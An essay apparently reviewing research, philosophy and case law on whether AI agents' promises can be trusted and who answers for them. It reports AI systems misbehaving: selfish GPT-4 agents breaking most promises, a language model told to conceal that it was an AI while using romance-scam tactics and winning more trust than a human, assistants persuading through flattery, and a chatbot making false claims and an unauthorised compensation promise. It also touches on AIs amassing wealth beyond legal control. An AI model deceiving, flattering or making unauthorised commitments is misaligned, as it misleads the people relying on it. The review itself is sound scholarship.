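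In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) ran the trust game online with 1,082 participants, for a quarter of the original amounts in pounds. In one version, B could write A a message. In another, B could either write a message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. Both players knew that ChatGPT's promises were available, but A had to guess whether B had used one. A pilot study suggested that guessing would be hard, because people could distinguish ChatGPT's messages from human ones barely more often than chance.

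| | No messages | B writes | B writes or picks a ChatGPT promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes in | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| B rolls | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| B promises to roll | | 56% | 82% |
| A goes in after a promise | | 62% | 57% |
| B rolls after promising | | 79% | 78% |

Many more B players made promises when the promises were ready-made than when they had to write their own messages, and those who promised kept their word just as often. A players believed each promise slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. The increase in promises and the drop in belief roughly cancelled out, so A players were about as willing to go in as when B players wrote their own messages.

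A players also became suspicious of silence. When B could have sent a promise with one click but sent nothing, only 9 of 32 A players went in. They were too pessimistic, because about two thirds of these silent B players rolled. A players were also too wary of promises. In this version, 43% of those who received a promise stayed out, even though a promise that B keeps 78% of the time makes going in worth $7.80 on average in the original dollars, compared with $5 for staying out.

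Bogliacino and colleagues had expected untrustworthy B players to use promises written by ChatGPT, perhaps to feel less guilty about breaking them. But B players who chose a ChatGPT promise kept it as often as those who wrote their own. This differs from Charness and Dufwenberg's small experiment with pre-printed promises, in which only 61% of those who promised kept their word.

The promisor was always a person. B chose to send the promise, decided whether to roll and received the money. The experiment is therefore evidence about situations like a salesperson using AI to draft an email, not about an AI agent that must keep the promise itself.

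An older experiment did put a machine in B's position. In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021), 162 participants in Pisa played the trust game with a lifelike robot, a box that spoke and lit up, or the actress who had recorded the voice for both. The machines' own software decided whether to roll. B sent A either a promise or a less committal message, such as "Good luck!"

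| B | A goes in without a promise | A goes in after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% |
| Box | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

None of these increases was statistically significant. Promises seemed to work better on participants who rated the robot or the actress as very human, but the groups compared had only 10 to 15 people each. The actress had to keep a blank face and wear the robot's hair and clothes, which may be why people trusted the machines more. The experiment shows that people will rely on a machine in this game, but it is weak evidence of how much a promise increases that reliance.

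### Treating machines worse than people

Other experiments have found that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared human and machine partners in several one-off games without messages. In its trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who could then give each player 70 or take 100 and leave the first player nothing.

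| | Partner is a person | Partner is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 74% | 78% |
| Second player shares after being trusted | 75% | 34% |
| Player cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they were less willing to return the AI's. They reported guilt about exploiting people but not AI. A person in B's position would thus behave as if *g*, the sensitivity to guilt, were much lower when A is a machine.

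*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* reports a similar pattern outside games. People who imagined finding an error in their favour on a restaurant bill were less willing to report it if the bill came from an AI system than if it came from a waitress, and lower guilt accounted for the difference. The study only measured what people said they would do. Attitudes may also depend on where people live, since *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* finds that the tendency to exploit AI agents isn't universal.

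People's lower guilt toward AI agents is a problem for an agent that relies on a person's promise. If people rolled as often as Karpus and colleagues' second players shared, going in would be worth 7.5 to a human A but only 3.4 to an AI, so the AI should stay out.

People's willingness to exploit AI matters less when the AI is the promisor. In the trust game, A can't exploit B, because A only chooses whether to rely on B, and A benefits from relying on a B who will roll. A's choice therefore depends on how likely B is to roll. This may be why first players in Karpus and colleagues' experiment trusted the AI as readily as they trusted people.

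But a larger experiment found less trust in AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 62% of participants trusted their partner in a one-off trust game when ChatGPT decided for the partner, compared with 74% when the partner decided. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate was 49% when ChatGPT decided and 56% when the partner did. A real person received ChatGPT's winnings, so participants weren't simply refusing to give money to a machine. When participants couldn't tell whether the partner or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did towards people.

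Participants' expectations may explain the two experiments' different results. Karpus and colleagues told participants that their AI was being developed to reason like a human, and participants expected it to cooperate like one. Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. Petrova (2026) points out in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that they were mistaken, since ChatGPT mostly made cooperative and generous choices. These participants also stated what they would do with a person and with ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

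If low expectations are the problem, a believable promise could help. None of these partners could send one.

### Agents that sometimes broke their promises

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that could make promises in a prisoner's dilemma. The 1,152 participants, students in three Chinese cities, played ten rounds with a new partner each time and exchanged messages before each choice. The agents all ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the prompt gave each agent one of three personas. A cooperative agent aimed to help the person, a selfish agent considered only its own score, and a fair agent balanced its own interest with the common interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

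Half of the participants knew whether their partners were people or machines. The table shows how often each side defected after promising to cooperate. Its figures come from an earlier version of the work, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

| Partner | Partner broke its promise | Participant broke their promise |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 45% | 45% |
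| Fair agent | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% |

Participants cooperated as often with fair agents as with people, but less often with the other two kinds of agent. They broke more promises to fair agents than to people, but also reached agreements with fair agents more often.

Surprisingly, agents that kept every promise did worse than agents that broke some. Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people, so distrust doesn't explain the result. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a partner who is certain to cooperate is also the safest one to cheat. On average, participants guessed that 54% of others had cooperated with fair agents and 39% with cooperative ones. Many evidently thought that others were taking advantage of the cooperative agents.

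Wang and colleagues found that participants cooperated most with agents given a fair persona, which occasionally broke their promises. The persona affected an agent's messages as well as its choices, so people may have cooperated because of how the fair agents argued rather than because of the breaches. A better test would keep the messages the same and vary only how often the agent broke its word.

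The risk that others will exploit an AI agent's reliability is not a reason for it to break promises now and then. A customer can't exploit the reliability of a shop's agent that promises a refund, so that agent can keep every promise without this risk. An agent negotiating a deal in which both sides must perform is more exposed, but it could make its promise conditional on the other side's performance, and then keep it.

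### When the difference disappears

Several features of these experiments could explain why people sometimes treat AI partners as well as they treat human ones. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) provides a useful comparison because its players couldn't exchange messages. In each group, three people and a computer-controlled player contributed to a shared pool for ten rounds. The people in some groups believed the fourth player was human, while those in other groups knew it was an AI. Any effect of this difference on contributions was smaller than 5% of what players had available to spend.

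| Experiment | Messages | Same partners throughout | How people treated known AI partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | No | No | Worse than people when they could exploit them |
| Dvorak and colleagues | No | No | Worse than people |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | As well as people, if the agents were fair |
| Mutzner and colleagues | No | Yes | Like people |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes | At least as well as people |

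Repeated interaction gives people a selfish reason to cooperate, so it matters less whether they would feel guilty about cheating a machine. But even in repeated games, knowing that a partner is a bot can reduce cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which bots won more cooperation than people did, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were bots. Another possible reason that Mutzner and colleagues' players ignored the AI label is that they saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the AI had done or respond to it individually.

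Messages can correct people's expectations before the first move, when participants facing the silent GPT-5.2 often misjudged it. The agent then has to act as it said it would, or people stop cooperating, as they did with selfish agents. The experiment with GPT-5.2 combined messages, repeated dealings and a partner that rarely defected first, so it can't show how much any one of these would help alone. An AI agent making a promise to a stranger it will never deal with again is in a harder position, closer to the one Wang and colleagues studied.

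### Whether people trust the right agents

GPT-5.2, the fair agents and the ChatGPT that Dvorak and colleagues used were all mostly cooperative, so people who trusted them usually did well. These experiments show that people can believe a machine, but give little evidence that they can tell a reliable one from an unreliable one. The selfish agents were an exception, and people cooperated with them least. But people saw the result of every round, so they soon had evidence that such agents broke their promises.

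People judge much worse without such evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how much people still relied on it.

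| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers as they went | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| Participants didn't learn them | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

When people did not have the correct answers, an assistant that had always been wrong was no less persuasive than one that had always been right. People tended to rely heavily on the assistants at first, and did so less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Of the assistants' tactics, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

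These assistants gave advice rather than promises, and people may judge a machine's knowledge differently from its intentions. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, whereas Dvorak and colleagues' participants expected less of ChatGPT than of people. But someone who receives a promise, like someone who receives advice, has to act before finding out whether the statement was reliable.

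In the trust game, A can learn something about B from its own payoffs, although the die makes them an imperfect guide. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be an agent that always rolls or one that, like the selfish agents, keeps 28% of its promises. After two payoffs of zero in a row, A should be about 95% sure that B is the unreliable one. A can't learn this way from a promise that falls due only once, or from an agent that keeps small promises and then breaks a large one.

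*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chatted for a week with two partners, a human operator and a language model. Both partners followed the same instructions for winning trust, based on romance scams, and the model was told never to reveal that it was an AI. At the end of the week, participants trusted the model considerably more than they trusted the human operator. After the researchers disclosed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

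## Who answers for an AI agent's promise

People can rely on an AI agent's promise without knowing whether the agent is reliable, as long as someone will pay them if the agent breaks it. But it isn't obvious whose promise it is. When a shop's chatbot writes "I promise to refund you by Friday", the chatbot may have made a promise, the shop may have made one through the chatbot, or nobody may have made one.

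### Whether an AI agent can make a promise

Philosophers call promising a speech act, something people do by speaking, like ordering or apologising. In the 1960s, John Searle set out conditions for a sincere promise.

1. The speaker says that they will do something in the future.
2. The listener would prefer them to do it.
3. It isn't already obvious that they would do it anyway.
4. The speaker intends to do it.
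5. The speaker intends the words to put them under an obligation to do it.

An agent's message can easily meet the first three conditions, but the last two concern the speaker's mind. Searle relaxed the fourth because people who never mean to keep a promise have still made one. Under his revision, they only have to take responsibility for having the intention. An agent that has no intentions and can't take responsibility would still fail the relaxed condition. ChatGPT can't take responsibility, as van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, so it can't promise. Green and Michel (2022) argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* that machines can perform speech acts under certain conditions, but they assign the responsibility to the people or companies behind the machine.

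The answer also depends on why promises bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several accounts of this, three of which have different implications for AI agents.

On John Rawls's account, promising is a convention whose rules create promises, much as the rules of baseball create home runs. People who benefit from a fair convention have to follow its rules, so someone who breaks a promise is free-riding. An agent with no interests seems unable to benefit from the convention, but a shop benefits when customers believe its agent. People could also extend the convention by agreeing on who is making the promise when an agent sends one, as they did for messages from companies.

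Thomas Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong when the promisor has deliberately led someone to expect something, knowing that they want to be sure of it, and then lets them down. This resembles guilt aversion, but it concerns what people owe each other rather than what motivates them. An AI agent may not have the aims this account requires, but a shop that uses the agent to reassure customers does. The account has trouble with promisors whom nobody believes, such as Scanlon's example of a friend who has broken so many promises that another one raises no expectations. An agent with a similar record would seem to owe nothing, so the least reliable promisors would have the weakest obligations.

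A third account, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, holds that a promise transfers a right. If you promise me a lift, I gain the authority to decide whether you must drive me. This explains why Alice, in the study by Wei and colleagues, could release the agent from its promise to book a room. But people can transfer only rights they hold. An agent whose principal can overrule it at any time has no right to decide what it will do, so it can promise only what its principal has authorised.

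### Löhr's responsibility gap

All three accounts can place the obligation on the principal. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this doesn't always work.

A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event, but nobody could have controlled or foreseen it. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004, gave the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings.

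Löhr thinks chatbots create a more personal kind of gap. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person, so if I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you can complain to me in a way that a passer-by can't. People can only describe conversations with chatbots in words like "promise", which imply that someone owes something to someone. But a chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anything, and nobody else wrote the message.

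The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for its owner. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. But Löhr imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that keeps learning from its user, and whose manual warns that it will make mistakes at first. It promises to buy a new product as soon as the product goes on sale, and then doesn't. Amazon can confirm that the program works as designed, but can't explain the failure or prevent the next one. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for this promise. Either people must extend the idea of responsibility to the chatbot, which Löhr prefers, or the chatbot's output isn't speech and people have no language for what it does.

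The example depends on the assistant working for the same person it disappoints, which is unusual. An agent that promises a shop's customer a refund works for the shop. The shop chose to let the agent discuss refunds, and it profits when customers trust the agent. The shop can't predict every message the agent will send, but the same is true of what a salesperson will say. People also take on obligations about things outside their control, as a builder does by guaranteeing a roof against storms.

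Even with Alexa 2.0, Amazon controls more than Löhr acknowledges. It can decide whether the assistant may promise to buy things later and whether the assistant has a tool for doing so. Without that tool, such a promise would be what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment, which a developer can detect in advance. A warning that the assistant is still learning is a weak excuse for such a promise, though it may excuse a bad recipe.

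Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The shop, the model's developer and the payment company could all be partly at fault for a missing refund, which would make it hard for the customer to work out whom to pursue.

Löhr's argument is stronger for smaller promises. If a chatbot says "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future", its developer has hardly made that promise to the user. But the user can treat the sentence as a forecast, perhaps a poor one, without deciding whether the chatbot owes them anything. *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein*, a lecture listed by VU Amsterdam, takes the similarly flexible view that a model's output counts as speech in some kinds of exchange but not others.

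### Speech from a speaker with nothing to lose

In *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) argues that speech loses its force without a vulnerable speaker behind it. People who break their word can lose friends, money or self-respect, but a chatbot loses none of these. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue similarly about machines' statements of fact, saying that people can stop believing a chatbot, but this isn't bad for the chatbot if it has no interests.

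An AI agent that loses nothing by breaking a promise is like a B in the trust game that loses nothing by taking the 14. But the loss doesn't have to fall on the speaker. An airline can lose customers and lawsuits when its recorded announcements are wrong. An agent's promise can likewise have force if breaking it exposes a company to a loss.

Apologies raise a similar problem, because a full apology includes a commitment not to repeat the wrong. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. It replied that it was "really sorry" and wanted to "make things right", with no information about what the answer had been. They argue that such apologies aren't genuine, because chatbots lack the necessary beliefs, intentions and moral agency. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever someone complains,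 even if they did nothing wrong. If a chatbot did better afterwards, this wouldn't show that it had decided to change when it apologised.

Magnus and colleagues also consider whether it could be useful to pretend that chatbots' apologies are real. Pretending that a chatbot makes statements can be useful because it draws attention to claims people can check, but pretending that it apologises mostly encourages fantasies about the chatbot. A promise seems to fall between the two. "I'll refund you by Friday" implies that the agent has an obligation, which may be a fiction, but it is also a claim about your bank account that you can check on Friday. Magnus and colleagues allow something similar for apologies, since a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid an error in future, even if it feels no remorse.

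### Performance or compensation

A promisee may therefore not need a promise in the full philosophical sense. In the trust game, A needs only a good enough chance that B will roll or that somebody will pay if B doesn't.

Suppose B rolls with probability *p*, and if B doesn't roll, A has a probability *r* of making B's principal pay 10, the average value of a roll to A. Going in is then worth

10*p* + 10*r*(1 − *p*)

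If *p* is 30%, going in is worth 3 without compensation, so A should stay out. With compensation and an *r* of 50%, going in is worth 6.5, so A should go in even though B probably won't roll. Compensation also gives the principal a reason to make B roll. If the principal receives B's payoffs, it gains 4 from a breach but pays an average of 10*r* in compensation, so keeping the promise is at least as good for it as breaking it once *r* reaches 40%.

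Deterrence also depends on how much a court awards. Courts sometimes award what the promisee would have had if the promisor had kept the promise (10 here), and sometimes only what the promisee gave up by relying on it (5). With the smaller award, *r* has to be at least 80% to deter the principal.

Money is also a poor substitute for keeping some promises. If an agent promises to keep a medical record private and then publishes it, payment can't make the record private again. In such cases, A needs a high *p* even if compensation is likely.

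### What the courts have decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the reduction wasn't available after travel, according to a page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within days, and spent months asking for a partial refund.

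Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. Customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another wasn't. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

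The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and didn't decide that the chatbot had made a binding promise. Air Canada had carelessly given Moffatt false information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. A company that had taken reasonable care with its chatbot might have won. The damages were meant to put Moffatt where they would have been without the false information, rather than to enforce the offer. That distinction had little practical effect here, because the award still came to the difference between the full and reduced fares.

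Companies have also lost some later cases over false information from AI. In 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a cosmetic-medicine company whose chatbot had wrongly called the company's two doctors specialists. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). In June 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for the content of its AI summaries (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault.

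In a Chinese case, however, a chatbot made an explicit promise, and the company behind it won. A user named Liang asked the general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it gave the wrong location for a campus. When Liang objected, it insisted that it was right and said it would pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* that the chatbot also advised Liang to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

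The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) gives the court's reasons. An AI system has no legal personality in China, so it couldn't make the promise itself. It also wasn't the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had set it up to offer compensation. Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such a statement, given the uncertainty of AI output and the company's prominent warnings.

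These results are compatible because the chatbots were deployed for different purposes. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its services, and refunds are an ordinary part of an airline's business. Users wouldn't expect a general chatbot like the Hangzhou company's to commit its developer to paying if it got a campus's location wrong. If the company had used the same model to handle refunds for its subscribers, its argument that it hadn't meant the model to make financial commitments would have been much weaker.

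### When an agent's promise binds its principal

The law of agency governs promises that people make for others, and courts could apply similar rules to AI. A human agent can bind the person they act for, called the principal, with express or implied authority. A manager has express authority if the owner of a bar tells them to buy a particular whisky. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) illustrates implied authority with a manager who is in charge of the menu and orders supplies for it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal may also have to accept its terms.

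The most useful rule for a customer is apparent authority. If a principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent may make a deal, the principal is bound by the deal even if its private instructions to the agent forbade it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, applies this rule to a shop whose chatbot offers a discount the shop never approved. The outcome depends on whether the shop led customers to think the chatbot could offer discounts. An agent can't create apparent authority just by announcing "I can sign for this company", because the company has done nothing to support the claim.

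Agency law doesn't fit AI perfectly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them rather than as agents. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* suggests applying agency law to autonomous AI anyway, partly because this avoids asking whether the principal intended each contract.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, published by the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), treats AI agents as tools. It is a template that becomes law only in countries that adopt it.

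- **Validity:** a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed what the automated system did.
- **Attribution:** the parties can agree on how to decide whose action it was. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- **Surprises:** under an optional rule, the other side can't rely on an action that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this.

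If a shop's agent sells a $1,000 bicycle for $900, the shop has to honour the sale even if it wanted $950. If a customer tricks the agent into selling it for $1, the optional rule would probably protect the shop. Without that rule, the shop would have to rely on ordinary contract law, including its rules about mistakes. UNCITRAL also keeps attribution separate from liability, so deciding that a message was the shop's doesn't settle whether it was a binding promise or what the shop owes for breaking it.

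The Singapore courts dealt with a surprise of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, B2C2's trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange, Quoine, cancelled the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine. It considered what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, and found that the programmer hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. That test will be harder to apply to a language model, whose developer doesn't write the rule behind each offer.

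Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form contracts without a person reviewing them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Act also applies when a customer's AI agent buys the wrong thing. Agent providers' contracts often make the customer responsible, though courts may refuse to enforce terms that shift all the responsibility.

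In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI browser can use Amazon's website for a customer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court held, on the facts before it, that the customer was the one accessing the website. The case concerned a computer-crime law rather than contracts, but the court likewise treated the AI's action as its user's.

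Businesses can settle many of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms for companies that use automated systems to deal with each other. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes protocols that let an agent show others the limits of its authority. If an agent shows that it is authorized to spend up to $500, a seller knows not to rely on its promise to pay $5,000.

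### Where liability fails

A human who claims to act for someone without real or apparent authority can usually be made to pay for the resulting loss. An AI agent that does the same has no money of its own, so the promisee has to find the person who set it up and show that they were at fault.

That person may be impossible to find. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that asking whether the parties formed a contract makes little sense until someone has established who acted and with what authority. A court can't order an anonymous account to pay, so *r* is close to zero for an agent nobody can trace, even if the law clearly makes its principal responsible.

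Some principals can't pay what they owe. Suppose a company's agent breaks promises to 1,000 customers, gaining 4 from each, and the company owes each of them 10. If the owners have already taken out the profits and left only 2,000 in the company's account, each customer recovers 2. The owners come out ahead even though every customer sued and won. Compulsory insurance would help the customers, but it would deter the company only if the premium rose with its agent's breaches.

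Many losses are too small to be worth pursuing. Moffatt's case took 15 months from the first flight to the decision, for a few hundred dollars. If only one customer in ten claims the 10 they are owed, a breach that gains the principal 4 costs it only 1 on average. The award would have to be at least 40 to remove the incentive to breach. Alternatively, an organisation could be allowed to sue on behalf of many people. In the Hamm case, a consumer organisation brought the claim, so no individual patient had to prove a loss.

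The promisee also has to prove the breach, which is difficult in the trust game because of the die. Civil courts generally ask which explanation is more likely. If B normally keeps 90% of its promises, there is only a 40% chance that B is to blame for a zero payoff, so A would lose the case without other evidence. If B keeps only half of its promises, the chance is 86% and A would win. A more reliable agent could therefore get away with an occasional breach more easily, unless a court could see a log of what it did.

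### Letting AI systems own property

If an AI agent had its own money, a promisee could sue the agent instead of looking for its principal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving some advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their main concern was AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Without such rights, they argued, people and these systems each have reason to strike first because neither can trust the other. Contracts would let them trade, and each would then lose future gains by starting a conflict.

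The right to sue would also make people's promises to AI systems more credible, because an AI that did its part of a deal could go to court if it wasn't paid. The right to own property would give an AI something to lose if it broke its own promises. If a selfish B had at least 10 in an account that a court could reach, it would face the same incentive as a solvent principal and would keep its promise if *r* was at least 40%.

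Companies have no feelings, yet the law gives them rights, including the right to be sued, which Schelling counted as a privilege. The law could likewise give an AI legal personality for practical reasons, without settling whether the AI is conscious or can promise in Searle's sense.

One objection is that a fine deters an agent only if the agent cares about money. Salib and Goldstein have in mind systems that pursue their own goals, and money is useful for almost any goal. But the agents in the catering experiments changed their behaviour when their instructions changed, so a principal might tell an agent to ignore the fine.

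If an AI agent could own money and answer for its own promises, its owner could use it to avoid liability. A shop could have its agent make promises in the agent's name, keep the profits, and leave the agent's account nearly empty. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and some critics feared that manufacturers would use it to escape responsibility. The law could require each agent to hold a minimum sum. It could also keep the owner liable, but then there would be much less reason for the agent to own anything.

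Copying makes ownership harder to define. If a thousand copies of an agent are running and one breaks a contract, a court has to decide whether the others must pay. The court could treat a registered account as the legal person, no matter which copies use it.

The most serious objection is that AI systems that can own property could accumulate wealth, hire people and gain political influence. If one became stronger than the state, no court could hold it to its contracts, and if it no longer needed anything from people, trade wouldn't restrain it either. An AI might also doubt the arrangement, because a legislature could repeal its rights.

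The UN's guide to its model law, however, describes automated systems as tools with no legal personality, and the Hangzhou court refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. A customer who is promised a refund by a well-known shop's agent loses little from this, because the shop has money and a court can find it. Contract rights for AI would help most when no solvent person is responsible for the agent's promises, but such an agent would also be the hardest for people to control.

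## Escrow, machine-checked contracts and readable code

A court can act only after an agent has broken its promise, and only if the promisee can find someone to sue. A promisor can instead make the promise credible in advance by handing over money it will lose if it breaks the promise, running its agent inside a system that blocks forbidden actions, or letting the promisee read the program that will make the decision. None of these commitment devices depends on the agent feeling guilt or minding lying.

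### A deposit in the trust game

Suppose B gives a neutral third party a deposit, *D*, before A decides whether to go in. The third party returns it if A gets 12 and keeps it if A gets nothing. If B doesn't roll, A always gets nothing, so B ends up with 14 − *D*. If B rolls, B loses the deposit only when the die shows a 1, one time in six, so B gets 10 − *D*/6 on average. Rolling is at least as good for B when

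10 − *D*/6 ≥ 14 − *D*

which simplifies to *D* ≥ 4.8.

If the third party could see whether B rolled, a deposit of 4 would be enough, and an honest B would always get it back. Because the die hides B's choice, the deposit has to be larger, and an honest B loses 0.8 on average. B still prefers this to having A stay out, because B gets 9.2 on average instead of 5.

When the result is weaker evidence of what B did, the deposit must be larger and an honest B loses more on average. If rolling succeeded only half the time, the deposit would have to be 8, and an honest B would lose 4 on average. If rolling succeeded less than 44% of the time, no deposit would work at these wages. One large enough to deter cheating would cost an honest B more than 5 on average, so B would prefer that A stay out.

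If the third party passes lost deposits on to A, the deposits also protect A. With a deposit of 4.8, A gets 4.8 when B doesn't roll, almost as much as by staying out, so A should go in even if B is only 4% likely to roll. But A could then profit by reporting a failure that never happened, so someone other than A has to check the result.

If B doesn't have 4.8 for a deposit, A can put 4.8 of B's wage of 14 in escrow, which means that a third party holds the money until B meets an agreed condition, in this case the project's success. This gives B the same incentive as a deposit without requiring any savings.

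A deposit can also make up for a weak reputation, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats the two as complements. In the repeated trust game with a 40% chance of another round, B's future business was worth about 0.7 less than the gain from a breach, so a deposit of about 0.7 covers the difference. The deposit has to grow with the amount of business, because a single deposit of 4.8 won't stop a firm from breaking 1,000 promises at once. *Tempting the Agent* therefore ties the deposit to the amount of activity the agent handles.

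### Whose money is at stake

A deposit works only if whoever would lose it can change what the agent does. An agent instructed to maximise sales may ignore a deposit, but a principal who would lose the money has a reason to rewrite those instructions. If an online marketplace pays the deposits for all its shops, a shop that cheats loses nothing unless the marketplace bills or bans it. If customers have to pay the deposits for their shopping agents, they may lose money because of behaviour that only the agent's developer can change.

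In *Resourced Authority* (2026), the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) bears the cost, losing a bond if someone verifies that the agent caused harm. The deployer's liability is capped at the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but has no cap if the agent exceeds them. The deployer therefore has a reason both to prevent harm and to keep the agent within its limits.

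*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents without bank accounts could deposit computing time instead. An agent that broke a contract would forfeit the deposit. This still deters a breach only if the operator cares about the loss, and an operator that can cheaply buy more computing time can treat it as a business expense.

Someone also has to hold the money and decide when to release it. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that pays out funds according to fixed rules, can do this without a trusted third party. Contracts that attach payments to actions worked best in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, but those contracts operated with perfect information about what each player did. A real smart contract can use only the data on the blockchain. It can return a deposit when a digital payment arrives, but if the payout depends on whether B's project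 succeeded, it needs an outside report, and both parties have to trust whoever supplies it.

### A proof before every action

An agent that has put down a deposit can still break its promise. If it sends someone's passport to a stranger, losing the deposit does little to help that person. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that blocks each of an agent's actions unless the agent first proves that the action complies with its contract.

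In the main example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agency earns 300 euros once its agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

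1. The parties write the conditions, the goal and the rules for ending the contract in a formal language that a computer can check. No formula can say whether a hotel is good, so they choose a language model and a prompt that will rate hotels from photos and reviews.
2. Both parties check the software that will enforce the contract, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the Airlock. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the 300 euros. The agency's agent runs inside it and can act on the outside world only through the tools the contract allows.
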